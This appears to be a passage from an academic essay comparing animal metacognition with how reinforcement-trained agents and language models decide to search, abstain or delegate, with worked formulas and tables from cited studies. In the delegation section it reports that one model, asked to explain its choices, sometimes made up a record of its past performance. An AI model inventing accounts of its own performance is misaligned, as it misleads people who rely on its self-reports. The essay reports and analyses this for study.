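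Another common finding is that confidence increases with the strength of the stimulus when people are right but decreases when they are wrong. All three models predict this. In the constructed subject, moving the averages from ±1 to ±2 makes the patterns easier. The evidence's average distance from zero then rises from 1.29 to 2.06 on correct trials but falls from 0.53 to 0.37 on errors, because evidence for a clear pattern rarely lands far on the wrong side. Proust cites experiments by Kepecs and colleagues in which the activity of neurons in rats predicted whether a choice was correct, and Fleming and Daw note that some of these neurons showed the same pattern. This is compatible with a confidence signal in the rats, but it doesn't show that they had a model of their own choices.

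A better test is whether making a choice improves the confidence judgement that follows. In the second-order model, the choice provides information about X_act, so confidence should distinguish right answers from wrong ones better after a choice than before it. The first-order model predicts no difference, because the evidence already determines the choice.

Siedlecka and colleagues (2016) had people judge whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied. Some decided before rating their confidence, and others rated it after seeing the word but before deciding. As the second-order model predicts, confidence matched accuracy better when people had already decided. However, those who decided first may also have had more time to think about the word, which would improve their ratings under the post-decisional model. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same time before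 the rating and have the second group press a key the experimenter had chosen.

Even a clear effect of choosing could come from a lookup table. With enough feedback, a system could store how often it had been right for each combination of X_conf and choice, and so reproduce the table above without predicting its choices. An experiment could distinguish a lookup table from a model of the system's own choices by making the choices less reliable without affecting X_conf, for instance by imposing a new time limit on them. A system with an accurate model could become less confident at once, while one with a lookup table would need new feedback.

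The monkey in the constructed case asks for help before it has made a choice, so it has no choice to evaluate. If the memory that would guide its choice also determines whether it looks, its signal fits the first-order model. To be second-order, the system would need a separate signal for looking and would have to use it to predict the outcome of its own retrieval attempt. The separate signal alone would not be enough, because the monkey could look whenever that signal was weak. Fleming and Daw mention a related model of human memory by Jang, Wallsten and Huber, in which recall and judgements of learning depend on two correlated states, so one could extend Fleming and Daw's approach to memory.

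The table applies each standard to the monkey's signal, treating the second-order model as a standard for self-knowledge too.

| Standard | Does the signal count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Carruthers and Williams | Only if it represents the memory | Control is not enough, but a crude representation would be |
| Perner | No | The monkey needs a thought that uses a concept such as remembering |
| Proust | Yes, if it produces a feeling the monkey can use | The feeling would guide an activity that aims at information |
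| Langland-Hassan | No, though it could contribute to self-knowledge in people | The signal may only indicate that the test is difficult |
| Greely | Possibly | It needs no separate mechanism, but it must be about the memory |
| Shea's argument about prediction errors | Yes, if its function is to get weak memories restored | What it represents depends on its function |
| Shea and colleagues | Yes, as system 1 metacognition | It carries information about the memory and controls looking |
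| Second-order model of Fleming and Daw | No | The signal triggers looking without predicting the monkey's own performance |

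## How reward training produces searching and abstaining in artificial agents

Researchers cannot look up which rewards shaped the signal in a monkey's brain, but they choose an artificial agent's rewards and can examine everything it stores. They can therefore find out how far reward alone can produce searching and abstaining, and what develops inside the agent as a result.

### Belief states and the value of information

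Agents need to search because part of the world is hidden from them. Computer scientists call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent's actions change the state of the world and bring rewards, but the agent receives only observations that depend on that state. To act as well as possible, it can keep a belief state, which is the probability of each possible state of the world given everything the agent has observed and done.

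In the two-tube game, the belief state is one number, b, the probability that the food is on the left. It is 0.5 for an agent that saw nothing. Suppose that the agent then hears a faint noise, and that such noises come from the baited tube three-quarters of the time. A noise from the left raises b to 0.75, and a second one raises it to 0.9. Whether the agent should look depends on the value of information:

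value of information = expected best value after looking − best value now − cost of looking.

Looking shows the agent where the food is, so the best value afterwards is 1. If looking carries a penalty of 0.2, the value of looking is 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 before any noise, 0.05 after one noise and −0.1 after two. The agent should therefore look after one noise and reach for the left tube after two.

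Uncertainty alone is not a reason to search. When b is 0.9, one more noise from the right would lower it only to 0.75, and the agent would still choose left. Waiting for that single noise would therefore not benefit it.

The probabilities in this calculation are all about where the food is. An agent with b at 0.5 represents the two places as equally likely, but it need not represent itself as unsure. A planner that works out the value of information comes closer to having a self-model, because it has to predict what it would do after each thing it might see. But it can make these predictions from facts about the game, such as the fact that reaching left gets the food if the food is on the left.

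### Learning what to remember

The agent with the lookup table had an easy task because its situations were already sorted into "saw nothing", "saw left" and "saw right". If the agent has to wait ten seconds before choosing, and by then the tubes look the same on every trial, it can't tell the trials apart from what is in front of it. It needs a memory, and it has to learn from reward what to store there.

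A recurrent neural network can learn this. At each step, it combines the current observation x with its previous internal state s to produce an action and a new internal state:

action(t) = f(x(t), s(t − 1))

s(t) = g(x(t), s(t − 1))

Training adjusts both f and g to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Looking helps the agent get reward on trials where it saw nothing and wastes effort on the others. If a change to g makes the internal state differ between these trials, f can use the difference to decide when to look, which increases reward. The network can thus develop an internal state that correlates with having seen nothing, without anyone labelling that state and without having to learn what a look will reveal.

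In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared networks like this with ideal agents on ten prediction tasks and four tasks in which the network chose repeatedly between two levers. The levers' payoffs changed between 20-step episodes, so the network had to find out each time which lever was better.

Pulling an unfamiliar lever is a form of search. In a constructed example, a familiar lever always gives a reward of 0.55, and an unfamiliar one is equally likely to give 1 every time or nothing every time. An agent with two pulls earns 1.10 if it uses only the familiar lever. If it starts with the unfamiliar lever, it earns 0.5 on average from the first pull and then chooses the better lever for the second, earning either 1 or 0.55. Its average total is 1.275. The first pull earns 0.05 less on average than the familiar lever would, but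 the information it provides raises the average reward from the second pull by 0.225.

The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents. When each lever either gives a reward or doesn't, the ideal agent only has to remember how often each lever has done one or the other. Mikulik and colleagues found that they could map the networks' internal states onto those of the ideal agents and still reproduce the networks' behaviour. The reverse mapping worked less well, probably because the networks also retained irrelevant details, such as the order of events. But in the lever tasks, the states of untrained networks also matched the ideal ones fairly closely, since a large random network preserves most of the information it receives. The close match in behaviour is therefore better evidence of what training achieved than the match in internal states.

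An agent can behave ideally without responding to ignorance in a special way. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. If such an agent has only one pull, it places the same value on a lever that it knows gives a reward half the time and a lever whose odds it doesn't know but expects to average one half. Further training made agents treat known and unknown odds differently, so reward can also teach agents to respond to a lack of knowledge.

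### Plans and world models from model-free learning

An agent that learns without a model of its environment can still learn to plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network that had learned the puzzle game Sokoban from reward. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Simple classifiers could predict from the network's internal activity how the agent would next step onto each square and which way it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed routes, which became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move.

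Bush and colleagues then showed that the routes guided what the agent did by editing the activity to favour a longer route than the agent would normally take. When they edited the last of the network's three layers, the agent took the longer path in 98.8 per cent of tests and pushed a box the longer way in 80.6 per cent. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent.

This weakens the link between flexible behaviour and model-based learning. An animal that adjusts at once to a new penalty may be planning, but it could have acquired that ability through model-free learning. The Sokoban agent's plans also include predictions of its own behaviour. However, it predicts moves on a board it can see in full, so these predictions don't concern what it knows.

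Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that some agents must have learned a model of their environment, however they were trained. The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed rules, and the agent must be able to observe its state fully and get from any state to any other. The agent must also be able to pursue many different goals, each with up to n successive steps, where n is more than 1. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, one can then work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

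|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 for goals of up to 10 steps and 0.07 for goals of up to 100.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. For example, one could ask it to make an unreliable machine work either more than k times in n attempts or at most k times. A competent agent pursues the goal it is more likely to achieve, so the value of k at which it switches goals shows roughly how often the machine works.

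The theorem does not apply to the agent with the lookup table, because that agent has only one goal. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent only has to reach goals with its next action, it may be impossible to learn anything about these probabilities from its choices. They reject the older theorem by Conant and Ashby that Nelson and Narens used to argue that the meta level needs a model. Richens and colleagues think the older theorem shows only that a certain kind of controller follows a fixed rule, which might be to do the same thing in every state.

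Even where the new theorem applies, the agent's world model predicts what will follow an action, but not what the agent knows or which action it will choose, so it is not yet a self-model. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see everything, which removes the need to search. Richens and colleagues say that it is unclear what an agent would have to learn if part of the world were hidden, and that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. An agent would have a reason to model its own knowledge if its success depended on what it knew, as a language model's does when it must decide whether to answer.

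### When answering is worth the risk

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are numbers that come to store many facts. When the model lacks a fact, it may still produce a plausible answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

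"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that language models guess partly because the usual tests reward it. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both errors and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests the paper examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues propose to tell the model a confidence threshold t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each error. In the rule for opt-out tests, declining then pays r = 0 and an error costs c = t/(1 − t). Since 1 + c is 1/(1 − t), the threshold c/(1 + c) is exactly t, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for 0.75, but by its own formula that penalty belongs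 to a threshold of two-thirds.)

A model with a single learned cutoff would do well at only one of these thresholds. It needs a graded confidence signal to follow whichever threshold it is given. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that confidence predicts when Gemma 27B abstains.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above 0.5. The model writes several responses to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Abstaining scores above average when all the model's answers are wrong and below average when most are right. The reward therefore teaches the model to abstain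 on questions it usually gets wrong, without anyone telling it which questions those are.

The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B performed when it had to answer without any documents. The model trained only on questions from CRAG, so the other three sets were unfamiliar. Each abstention rate is 100% minus the rates of correct and wrong answers.

| Question set | Before training: correct / wrong / abstained | After training: correct / wrong / abstained |
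|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 40% / 45% / 15% | 39% / 16% / 45% |
| Natural Questions | 44% / 49% / 7% | 44% / 31% / 25% |
| HotpotQA | 34% / 54% / 12% | 33% / 19% / 48% |
| MuSiQue | 11% / 65% / 25% | 8% / 16% / 76% |

The model abstained selectively. On HotpotQA, it stopped answering about 36 per cent of the questions. If it had chosen these at random from those it used to answer, the share of all questions it answered correctly would have fallen from 34 to about 20 per cent, but it fell by less than one percentage point. By the standard researchers apply to monkeys, the decision to decline depends on something related to accuracy.

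On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, the trained model answered 24 per cent of the questions and got only a third of those right. An agent that followed the threshold accurately would be right more than half the time on the questions it chose to answer, however hard the set was. The model had learned to decline harder questions more often, but it was still overconfident about the ones it answered.

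Raising the reward for abstaining makes the model abstain more often, as the opt-out rule predicts. When the model had documents to consult, it abstained on 15, 24 and 34 per cent of CRAG questions at rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Errors fell from 27 to 19 to 16 per cent. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the size of this reward controls the balance between accuracy and errors.

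The method can fail, however. *KARL* (2026) describes models that abstain so much early in training that they never recover. Once a model responds to a question with "I don't know" every time, all its responses earn the same reward, and it has no better response to learn from. It may then keep declining questions it could have learned to answer.

Wei and colleagues think the model they trained with the three-way reward came to recognise the limits of its knowledge. Abstaining on the right training questions isn't enough to establish this, as their comparison with another method shows. For that method, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and taught a model to say "I don't know" wherever all 256 were wrong. Before this training, the model solved 83 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Afterwards, it abstained on 91 per cent and solved only 2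 per cent. It had learned from accurate information about its own failures, but its abstentions did not match its abilities. The model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 3 per cent of the problems and solved 85 per cent.

### Rewarding useful searches

A model that can call a search engine can look up an answer it lacks instead of abstaining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, rewarded models for searching at the right steps as well as for reaching the right answer. They counted a search as unnecessary if the model gave the same answer without searching when given the search query as a separate question. They counted a search as missed if the model didn't use the search engine at a step and another model judged that step to be wrong.

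If the final answer is correct and in the required format, the reward is

1 + 0.4 × (share of steps with neither a needless nor a missed search).

The table compares versions of this reward for a model with 3 billion parameters. The figures are averages over seven question sets, only two of which supplied training questions. Needless searches are given as a share of the steps with a search, and missed searches as a share of the steps without one.

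| What the reward covers | Needless searches | Missed searches | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer and format only | 6.1% | 47.5% | 59.3% |
| Also needless searches | 4.9% | 52.7% | 58.8% |
| Also missed searches | 6.6% | 16.9% | 63.3% |
| Also both | 4.9% | 38.1% | 64.1% |

A reward that discouraged only needless searches made the model miss more of the searches it needed. Discouraging only missed searches cut them by almost two-thirds but slightly increased needless ones. A reward that discouraged both gave the most correct answers. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it lowered needless searches from 5.2 to 2.3 per cent and missed ones from 43.3 to 32.6 per cent. The abstract compares the 2.3 per cent with over 27 per cent, but the higher figure comes from models in earlier work.

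Even after training, the larger model was wrong in about a third of the steps where it didn't search. A model can have the facts it needs and still reason badly, so not all of these errors are failures to notice missing knowledge. *MetaRAG* (2026) excludes cases in which the model had enough evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. It rewards a model for searching or answering in line with the model's own estimate of whether it can answer. The rate of missed searches was 30.1 per cent with this method, compared with 35.6 per cent with another training method.

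*Search Wisely* (2025) attributes both kinds of mistake to poor awareness of what the model knows. As evidence, it reports that models are more often right when they assign a higher probability to the words of their search queries. This probability could be a useful confidence signal, but the correlation could exist even if the model perceives nothing about its own knowledge.

### A fact about the agent

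In the tubes task, an onlooker who watches the baiting can tell whether the monkey needs to look, because that depends on whether the monkey could see where the food went. Whether a language model needs to search depends instead on what its parameters already hold, which an onlooker cannot tell from watching it receive a question. When two models receive the same question, the best policy may be for one to answer and the other to search.

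Some training methods base the reward partly on whether the model needs to search. Wu and colleagues count a search as needless only if the model that made it could answer without it. *SAAS* (2026) sorts questions by whether the model needs to search to answer them. When it does, the reward penalises only searches beyond the smallest number that led to a correct answer. When the need is unclear, it penalises none. To maximise reward, a model must therefore search in a way that tracks its own ability to answer without searching.

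Hampton's memory test is a closer parallel than the tubes, since a monkey that saw the picture may or may not still remember it. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday may spread its probability over many dates, while one that knows it may put nearly all the probability on one date. The model could search whenever no date stands out. The spread depends on what the model's parameters store, but as with the tubes, it can still be uncertainty about the birthday rather than about the model.

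Uncertainty about one's own competence differs from uncertainty about the answer to a question. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to one date for a battle, but is right only 60 per cent of the time when it gives that probability to a battle's date. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining earns 0, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.75. The 0.9 is above this threshold, but the model should abstain because its actual reliability is 60 per cent, so answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average.

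A self-model could contain this record of overconfidence and use it to correct the 0.9. But training could instead raise the cutoff for questions about battles from 0.75 to, say, 0.97. The model would then abstain as it would if it had corrected for its overconfidence, but without representing its own reliability. The self-model and the raised cutoff would lead to different behavior only if the model's reliability changed, as with Fleming and Daw's second-order model and a lookup table.

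### Topic and wording as substitutes

A model might be able to predict its mistakes without a signal that depends on the particular fact. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that if a model is strong in science and weak in history, the subject of a question helps predict whether the model will get it wrong. A system that relies on the subject responds to the question rather than to what the model knows.

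A hypothetical example shows how much such a cue could achieve. Half the questions are about science and half are about history. The model answers 90 per cent of the science questions correctly and 30 per cent of the history questions. The model loses 1 point for each error.

| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.20 |
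| Answer only science | 45% | 5% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Answer exactly what it would get right | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.60 |

A model that used only a question's topic to decide when to abstain would achieve half of the possible improvement over constant guessing. Reward training would therefore favour this policy over constant guessing, and the model would appear to know its limits. But it would decline every history question, including those it could answer, and would have no basis for deciding when to abstain on a new subject.

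Success on unfamiliar questions makes such shortcuts less likely but doesn't exclude them. HotpotQA and MuSiQue may share features with CRAG that are associated with failure, such as obscure names or questions that combine several facts. Wei and colleagues also tested their model on the CRAG questions that almost none of their methods could answer, and it abstained on 84.5 per cent of them, but the wording of these questions may show that they are hard. The small loss of correct answers on HotpotQA is better evidence against shortcuts, because a crude topic rule would probably have lost more.

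Researchers can also estimate how much outside cues explain by having a different model make the predictions. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two large models to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct. One of them, Qwen, predicted the other's correctness better than the other did, which suggests that having produced an answer gives a model little special insight into it. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) adds that models often succeed and fail on the same questions, so an outside model's difficulties can predict the target's. This overlap could hide a private signal in the target, because the outside model would predict well even if the target had one.

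A more direct experiment would change what a model knows while keeping the questions alike. Researchers could invent 200 people with similar names and teach a model the birthdays of a random half. Questions about all 200 birthdays would share a topic and wording, so the model could not use either to tell which birthdays it had learned. The model would also read about the other 100 people equally often, without their birthdays, so that a familiar name would not indicate a learned birthday. If the model then searched mainly for the birthdays it had never learned, without any reward for searching on these questions, its policy would have to depend on what its parameters stored. The policy might still be using the spread of the model's probabilities over dates as its signal.

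## What language models use when they abstain or delegate

Ordinary chat models also abstain when a prompt gives them the option, even without the special rewards described above. Their abstaining could have the same kinds of explanation that researchers have tested in animals. A model might react to the wording or topic of the question, as an animal might react to a visible feature of the test. The option to abstain might compete with the possible answers, which corresponds to response competition in animals. Or the model might use an internal confidence signal, which corresponds to memory strength.

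Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that language models could estimate fairly accurately whether their answers to multiple-choice questions were correct. But a model can have information about its accuracy without using it to decide whether to answer.

### Abstaining on multiple-choice questions

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues examined whether models use this information. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. In the forced phase, the models had to choose an answer. The researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen answer, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. In the free phase, the models could also abstain by choosing a fifth option. The researchers warned them in the prompt that some questions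 might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

GPT-4o answered 63.7 per cent of the questions correctly in the forced phase. In the free phase, it abstained on 56.6 per cent and answered 69.1 per cent of the rest correctly. If it was equally accurate on that second group in the forced phase, it had correctly answered about 60 per cent of the questions it later declined, so it was only slightly selective.

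To find out what predicted abstention, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic model:

Pr(abstain) = 1/(1 + e^(−(β₀ + β_C·C + β_D·D)))

C is the model's confidence in the forced phase, and D is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that answered the question correctly. For Gemma, β₀ is 2.69, β_C is −5.58 and β_D is −0.84. On a question of average difficulty, Gemma's predicted chance of abstaining is 61 per cent at a confidence of 0.3, 34 per cent at 0.5 and 15 per cent at 0.7.

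For GPT-4o, confidence had a standardised effect of 0.99, about ten times that of difficulty, the question's wording or how easily Wikipedia could supply relevant text. But confidence alone gave a pseudo-R² of only 0.106, where 0 means no improvement over a constant prediction. The control for wording was also coarse. It reduced each question to ten numbers, which captured 23 per cent of the variation in a standard numerical representation of the questions, so it could have missed a more specific cue.

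### A fifth option in competition with four answers

Response competition could also explain why confidence predicts abstention. A language model gives each possible response a score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

In the following constructed example, abstaining always has a score of 1, whatever the question.

| Scores of the four answers | Best answer, if the model must choose | Best answer, if it may abstain | Abstaining |
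|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0, 0 | 87% | 78% | 11% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 25% | 18% | 29% |
| 0.5, −2.5, −2.5, −2.5 | 87% | 36% | 59% |

A model that picks the most probable response answers the question in the top row and abstains on the question in the middle row. Its confidence in the forced phase predicts this difference, even though the appeal of abstaining stays constant and the model never compares its confidence with a threshold. Smith's 2008 model of monkeys works similarly.

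Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma's internal activity just before it answered in the forced phase predicted whether it would abstain in the free phase, even after they controlled for the probabilities of all four answers. They infer that the model represents confidence more richly than its probabilities reveal. But the extra information could be the overall level of the scores. The top and bottom rows have the same probabilities when the model must choose, but the model abstains only in the bottom row, where every answer has a lower score.

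The relative probabilities of the four answers changed once the models could abstain, and changed more when they did abstain. This counts against the simplest form of competition, in which adding an option with a fixed score would leave them unchanged. DeepSeek's top answer from the forced phase still ranked first among the four on 92 per cent of the questions it answered in the free phase, but on only 67 per cent of those it declined. However, the prompt had also changed, and a new prompt can more easily displace a top answer with a small lead.

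### Steering Gemma towards answering

In a third phase, Kumaran and colleagues intervened in Gemma's internal activity. They ranked questions it had answered correctly by the gap between its confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining:

m = max(C₁, C₂, C₃, C₄) − C_abstain

The researchers then selected 25 questions with a large gap, where confidence averaged 0.64 for the best answer and 0.12 for abstaining, and 25 with a small gap, where the averages were 0.29 and 0.27. They subtracted Gemma's average activity on the second group from its average activity on the first to get a steering vector, a pattern they could add to Gemma's activity or subtract from it.

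They tested the vector on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on about 28 per cent of them without steering, 66.5 per cent with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0 per cent with the strongest steering towards high confidence. They used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect passed through each intermediate step. A shift in confidence from abstaining to the answers accounted for 67.1 per cent of the effect, and a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence accounted for another 26.2 per cent.

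However, the gap m also determined whether Gemma abstained, because Gemma picked the most probable response and so abstained exactly when m was below zero. Steering might therefore have pushed Gemma directly towards or away from the fifth option, without changing any assessment of what it knew. The main step in the mediation analysis is a change in the same gap, so it was almost bound to account for much of the effect. The change in confidence in the answers is not independent evidence either, because the five probabilities must add up to one.

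The researchers built the vector only from questions that Gemma had answered, so it does not directly contrast answering with abstaining. But in the group with small gaps, abstaining was almost as probable as the best answer. They also repeated the mediation analysis controlling for difficulty, which raised the main share to 71.0 per cent, but this analysis used the same gap.

The forced phase answers the objection better because confidence measured before the models could abstain still predicted abstention, and it can't simply reflect a tendency to choose the fifth option. But this evidence is correlational, and the causal evidence comes from a vector that mixes confidence with the choice itself. A better experiment would build the vector from confident and unconfident answers in the forced phase, then test whether it changed abstention in the free phase. If it did, that would show that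 confidence in the answers affects abstention, but response competition also predicts this effect.

### Thresholds and verbal confidence

In the last phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. For GPT-4o, the threshold and the model's confidence in the forced phase had similar effects on abstention (1.03 and 1.09). Adding confidence to a statistical model that used only the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24.

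A model that followed the instruction exactly would be equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence matched the threshold, so its value in the table's last column would be 80 per cent.

| Model | Abstained in the free phase | Confidence at which it abstained half the time | Threshold at which it abstained half the time when 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 46% |
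| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 68% | 67% |

With its published coefficients, the model based on confidence alone would predict 56 per cent for GPT-4o rather than 77. At this level of confidence, all four language models abstained more readily than the instruction required, though DeepSeek came close to the requirement. Gemma mostly did not follow the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 rephrasings and used one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100 per cent. Language models can adjust how cautious they are when the threshold changes, but an instruction could cause this just by raising the score of the fifth option.

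Kumaran and colleagues also measured verbal confidence. In a separate run, each model saw the question with its own answer and rated the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Adding these ratings to probability-based confidence improved the prediction of abstention in all four models. The researchers compare this result to Fleming and Daw's second-order model, in which a system judges its choice partly from separate evidence, but acknowledge that the result doesn't establish such a process.

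Verbal confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Given one right and one wrong answer, it ranked the right one higher only 53 to 60 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 63 to 75 per cent for the other measure. Gemma's figure was 53 per cent, barely above chance, yet its verbal confidence added more to the prediction of free abstention than the other measure did. Both the confidence rating and the abstention might reflect a vague impression that the question is obscure. That impression would have to depend on the answer options, because Gemma's activity at the end of the question, before the options appeared, did not predict its verbal confidence.

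### Delegating to a teammate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted animal tests so that models had to act on their confidence instead of reporting it. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and the goal is to maximise the number of questions the team gets right. The model first sees how the teammate did on 50 other questions. Because errors carry no extra penalty, the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is higher than the teammate's.

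A model that gets 90 per cent of one half of the questions right and 10 per cent of the other half would score 50 per cent alone. So would a teammate that gets 50 per cent of each half right. If the model delegated only the harder half, the team would score 70 per cent.

Ackerman first tested which questions each model could answer without a teammate. When analyzing delegation, Ackerman controlled for surface signs of difficulty, including the topic, the type of answer, human difficulty ratings, the question's length and its share of non-alphabetic characters. For some models, the controls also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the partial correlation between answering a question correctly in the first test and later choosing to answer it rather than delegate was at most 0.3, and few models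 succeeded on all four sets.

Whether an answer was right is only a rough measure of a model's confidence. For models whose probabilities are available, Ackerman also used the entropy of the model's original choice among the options. Entropy extends the formula for the information in a gamble to more than two outcomes. With four options, it is 2 bits when all are equally probable and about 0.24 bits when one has a probability of 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each. After the same controls, the partial correlation between entropy and delegation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. The highest correlations for correctness and entropy correspond to about 9 and 25 per cent of the variation in delegation that the surface signs left unexplained.

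Newer models generally did better, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 performed poorly. The OpenAI models were almost always biased towards answering, which may explain GPT-5's result. When Opus 4.1 was allowed to explain its decisions, it sometimes made up a record of its past performance or contradicted its own reasoning. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did better than its stronger member would have done alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

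The surface signs often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did. Nearly 30 per cent of the signs that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. Several models, for instance, delegated more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at these. Surface difficulty mattered even more in a version closer to the usual opt-out test, in which a model gained a point for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer and could pass instead of answering.

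To test for response competition, Ackerman had models that had succeeded in the main game first choose only whether to answer or delegate. If they chose to answer, they then received the question again. These models generally still succeeded, though less clearly, so competition between answers and delegation in the model's output doesn't fully explain their choices. But unlike Hampton's monkeys, which chose before the test appeared, the models had the question when they decided, so possible answers could still have competed inside the network.

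### Avoiding an earlier answer

Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, asks for something closer to a self-model. A model sees a question it has answered before and is told that its answer was wrong, but not what the answer was. If it can predict what it would say, it should say something else. Since a new prompt can change an answer by itself, Ackerman compared this with a prompt saying that the answer had been lost:

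score = (changes after "wrong" − changes after "lost") / (1 − changes after "lost")

If a model changes 50 per cent of its answers after the first prompt and 20 per cent after the second, its score is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

A model could also change its answers by choosing at random, picking implausible options or adding noise to its choices. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these strategies could explain. Claude 3 Haiku did not change its answers significantly more often on either set. Grok 3 and Qwen 3 did, but their choices also became less certain, so added noise could explain their success.

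Even the three successful models may not have predicted their own answers. A model told that its answer was wrong could reject the most plausible option and choose the next best, which would pass all the checks without the model representing the rejected option as its own. One could test this by telling the model that somebody else had answered wrongly. A model that only avoids the obvious option should change its answer just as often as when told that its own answer was wrong, while a model that predicts itself should change it less often.

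### Training models to report what they know

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models a factual question and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answer. They measured how well the two matched with

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate),

where the hit rate is how often the model says yes to questions it gets right, the false-alarm rate is how often it says yes to those it gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If a model says yes to 71 per cent of the first kind and 31 per cent of the second, d′ is about 1. If its reports are unrelated to its accuracy, d′ is 0.

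This measure corrects for a model's tendency to answer yes to nearly every question about whether it knows something. Gemini 3 Flash's reports matched its performance on 91 per cent of questions, but mainly because it got 93 per cent right and answered yes on 96 per cent. Its d′ was 0.68, compared with 0.94 for GPT 5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Park and colleagues then trained five small models by making many slightly altered copies of each and shifting its parameters towards the copies that scored best. A copy earned two points for a correct answer it claimed to know, none for a wrong answer it claimed to know, and one for any answer it didn't claim to know. The models' d′ ranged from 0.04 to 0.64 before training and from 0.89 to 1.02 afterwards. The three Qwen models also got better at saying "I don't know" when given a prompt that wasn't used in training.

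To rule out familiarity from earlier training, Park and colleagues taught a small Qwen model the answers to half of a set of questions about invented events. They then trained it, on real trivia only, to report whether it knew an answer. Its d′ on the invented questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65. But the model had practised the questions it could answer, so it could have recognised them as familiar without checking whether it could retrieve the answers. Its reports matched its performance on only 49 per cent of the invented questions, about what it would have scored by always saying no. Since d′ was positive, the model must have rarely said yes, so the improvement may rest on very few such reports.

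Familiarity may be one of the signals inside language models. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activity into distinct features. They found some features that were active for entities familiar to the model and others that were active for unfamiliar ones. To find features that weren't specific to one topic, they ranked each feature by its worst performance across players, songs, cities and films. The best features were in the middle layers and worked across all four categories.

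Such a feature could work like the internal flag that Hampton suggested for monkeys. But a model may recognise a footballer and still not know his birthday. As with Carruthers's "unknown" signal, it is also unclear whether the feature represents the name as unfamiliar or the model as ignorant.

### Information an onlooker lacks

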